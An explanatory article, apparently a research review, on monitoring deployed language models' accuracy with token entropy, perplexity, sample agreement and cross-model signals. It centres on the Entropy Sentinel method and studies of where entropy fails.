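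A language model's answer often has no single correct label. A letter, for example, can be accurate but badly written, so companies often use another language model, called a judge, to score answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, point out that the cost of judging grows with traffic, so companies score only a small part of it.

### Token entropy, perplexity and agreement

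Token entropy is the entropy of the distribution for one token. Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the model writes the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and gives token $y_t$ the probability $p_t(y_t)$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t(y_t)\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their geometric mean is 0.71 and the perplexity is 1/0.71, or 1.41. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has probability 1. Commercial services disclose at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. That seems to be enough for entropy, since the AUROCs barely changed when Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used the full vocabulary on one model.

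Agreement between repeated samples, also called self-consistency, doesn't depend on how the model words its answers. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how often the final answers match. If seven of ten further samples match the first answer, its agreement is 0.7. Semantic entropy, a related measure, groups answers by meaning and computes entropy from the share of answers in each group.

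Agreement among a model's samples can separate right from wrong answers much better than token probabilities can. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, agreement over 100 samples had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities.

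Generating 100 answers to every question is too expensive for most services. Zollo and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict agreement from a single answer, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.71. When they applied it to another language or dataset, its calibration error averaged 0.11, compared with 0.18 for token probabilities.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model chose option D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The two measurements must come from different settings, because a model that certain would have answered D in almost every sample.

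Neither measure detects an error that the model makes confidently every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88 on trivia questions, but one model gave many wrong answers with an entropy near zero. When they withheld another model's high-entropy answers to biomedical questions, they could not get its error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding a classifier trained on labelled answers helped.

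### How Entropy Sentinel estimates accuracy

Entropy Sentinel estimates the accuracy of a slice of traffic, such as all questions about medicines:

1. Record the entropy of each token in an answer. Together these form the entropy trace.
2. Summarize the trace in 17 statistics. Eleven describe the entropies: their mean, standard deviation, maximum, total, skewness, kurtosis and five percentiles. The other six use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and include perplexity.
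3. Train a small classifier on labelled answers to predict the probability that an answer is correct.
4. Average these predictions over the slice.

The 17 statistics give only 14 different rankings of the answers, because some are the same quantity in another form. None is reliable for every model. For GPT-OSS 20B on school arithmetic, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.33, so correct answers usually had higher perplexity than wrong ones. Total entropy did much better, at 0.79, but it grows with the length of the answer. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, and one cut off before reaching a result would probably count as wrong, so total entropy may partly detect answers that were too long.

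Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested the method on ten science and mathematics benchmarks and nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. In the main test, they trained the classifier on two benchmarks, the easy GSM8K (school arithmetic) and the hard OlympiadBench, using 10 of the 17 statistics. They then estimated accuracy on the other eight benchmarks. The table also shows how closely a version trained on chat conversations followed a judge's scores.

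| Model | Mean error on the eight benchmarks, in points | Correlation with the judge on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | −0.22 |

The benchmark errors of 3 to 15 points depend on a good choice of training data. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro chose their training pair, one easy and one hard benchmark, in advance. It was the best of all 45 possible pairs, with a median error of 9 points across models and settings. The worst pair, two hard benchmarks, had a median error of 26 points. The classifier apparently needs examples of both confident successes and uncertain failures.

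A simple threshold did as well as the classifier or better, but only with a well-chosen statistic. Average thresholded confidence, which counts the inputs on one side of a cut-off, can use any of the 17 statistics. With each answer's highest token entropy, its median error over all training sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. With the easy and hard pair, both had an error of 9 points. But the median error rose to 15 points with mean entropy and 17 with perplexity, so an operator would need labelled tests to find a good statistic. The classifier has the advantage that it can also learn from a judge's scores, which are not simply right or wrong.

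For the chat test, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used about 1,300 turns from real users' conversations, sorted into 11 categories. GPT-5.4 mini scored each response from 1 to 10. The researchers trained on ten categories and predicted the average score of the eleventh, repeating this for each category. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was clearly above zero for only four of the nine models. Each correlation rests on 11 points, so the results for the other five are uncertain too. For GPT-OSS 20B, the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.86. Agreement with one judge is also weak evidence of quality if the judge is biased.

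The relationship between entropy and performance can also change direction. In the reported figures for the four models with strong correlations, categories with higher mean entropy received higher scores, whereas in mathematics wrong answers usually had higher entropy. This may be because tasks such as creative writing allow many good wordings. An alarm that treats every rise in entropy as a drop in performance could therefore fire because users asked for more stories.

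A new prompt, answer format or temperature can also change the entropies without changing the quality of the answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining the classifier after such changes.

### Why an average can be accurate when single predictions are not

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 90% of questions about opening hours correctly and 60% of questions about medicines. Estimating the accuracy of each slice requires only that the predictions be right on average, so a classifier that predicts 0.9 for every answer about opening hours and 0.6 for every answer about medicines estimates both accuracies exactly. But it cannot separate right from wrong answers within either slice, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

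Random errors in the predictions also tend to cancel. If each prediction is typically 0.2 too high or too low, independently of the others, the average over 400 answers is typically off by only 0.01. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the predictions share. If the classifier scores every answer about a new drug 0.1 too high, the average for those answers is also 0.1 too high, however many the hospital collects.

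Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found little relation between success on single answers and success on slices. The AUROC for single answers explained less than 1% of the variation in slice error when they trained on the easy and hard pair, and about 10% when they trained on two benchmarks of medium difficulty. A hospital could therefore learn that answers about medicines are often wrong without learning which answers are wrong. However, their tests compared different benchmarks and did not follow one service over time.

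### Using a second model's surprise

In Gorbett's method, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer. The signal is the perplexity of that answer under the second model's probabilities $p_v$:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Suppose the first model gives the one-token answer "1942" a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.02. The answer's perplexity is 1.05 under the first model and 50 under the second. The forward pass used to compute the second model's perplexity also gives cross-model entropy, which is that model's average token entropy over the answer.

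The table gives the mean AUROC for separating wrong from right answers. The seven models had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, and each benchmark used 14 or 15 pairs of them.

| Benchmark | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
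| TriviaQA without a source text | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Cross-model perplexity was clearly better than the answering model's entropy only on the multiple-choice questions. It failed when Qwen-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a source text. The AUROC was 0.42, so Qwen tended to assign higher perplexity to correct answers than to wrong ones. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%, and Gorbett attributes the failure to shared gaps in knowledge.

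Shared errors may not be the whole explanation, because the perplexity of Mistral's answers under its own probabilities, which doesn't involve Qwen, had an even lower AUROC of 0.30. Wording may have contributed, since a correct answer has high perplexity if the model gave most of the probability to a different phrase. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to wording, and its AUROC for the same pair was 0.77. The AUROC of Mistral's own entropy was 0.85.

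A second model needs much less computation to read the first model's answer than to write its own, but writing its own can provide a better check. On GSM8K, comparing the two models' final answers gave an AUROC of 0.90. The second model was often much better at arithmetic than the first, so its answer was close to a true label. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, and an operator of one of the strongest models may not have a second model that accurate.

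### Flat entropy with falling accuracy

*Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (Gamal Eldin, 2026) argues that token entropy gives no information about whether an answer is correct. The study measured mean entropy on three categories of task, from easiest to hardest. Llama models answered physics questions, and GPT-4o-mini solved mathematics problems.

| Model | Tasks per category | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
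|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 6 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 0.34, 0.36, 0.36 |
| Llama 8B | 6 | 67%, 0%, 17% | 0.36, 0.35, 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | 6 | 100%, 67%, 17% | 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,000 | 95%, 82%, 62% | 0.17, 0.17, 0.19 |

The Llama results are weak evidence because each category has only six tasks. One answer changes accuracy by 17 points, and a test that finds no significant difference in entropy could easily have missed a real one. The GPT-4o-mini result is much stronger evidence. An alarm on mean entropy could well miss a change in traffic that cut accuracy from 95% to 62%.

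But the study compared only category averages, so it does not show that entropy fails to separate individual right answers from wrong ones. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested the same model on GSM8K, the easiest category in Gamal Eldin's test. Perplexity and mean entropy each separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68.

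In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to each of 500 competition problems. Mean entropy averaged 0.18 for correct answers and 0.37 for wrong ones, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75.

These averages also show that Gamal Eldin's definition of "flat", which allowed category means to differ by up to 0.10, was too loose. If correct and wrong answers kept the averages that Ding and colleagues measured, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 62% would raise mean entropy by only 0.06, which would still count as flat. GPT-4o-mini's actual rise was smaller, at 0.014.

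The paper's theoretical argument does not rule out entropy as a useful signal either. It shows that entropy depends only on the model's weights, the temperature and the text so far. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the same things, so the two can be related.

Ding and colleagues also found that wrong answers had lower entropy on problems the model rarely solved than on problems it usually solved. If traffic shifts towards questions that the model consistently gets wrong, many of the new errors may therefore have fairly low entropy. This may help explain how accuracy can fall without much change in entropy.

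How well entropy signals failure also depends on the task. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that the entropies of working and failing programs overlapped heavily. In *Absurd World* (2026), by contrast, models from OpenAI and Google tended to score lower on reasoning tasks where their average entropy was higher.

### Which models the tests cover

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 20 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered only 18 questions. Villani and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, but only on questions with short answers. None of these studies covers the largest models in use at the end of 2026, and Phillips and colleagues warn that such models may fail in different ways.

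Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, even within one family. Mean entropy was about 0.35 for the two smaller Llama models and 0.10 for the largest, so a threshold set on a small model would be far too high for the large one. An operator has to test the signal on the deployed model's own labelled answers to easy and hard questions.

Some providers do not disclose token probabilities, so Entropy Sentinel cannot be used with their models. The operator can still compare repeated answers, or run an openly available second model on the answers, because both methods need only the text.
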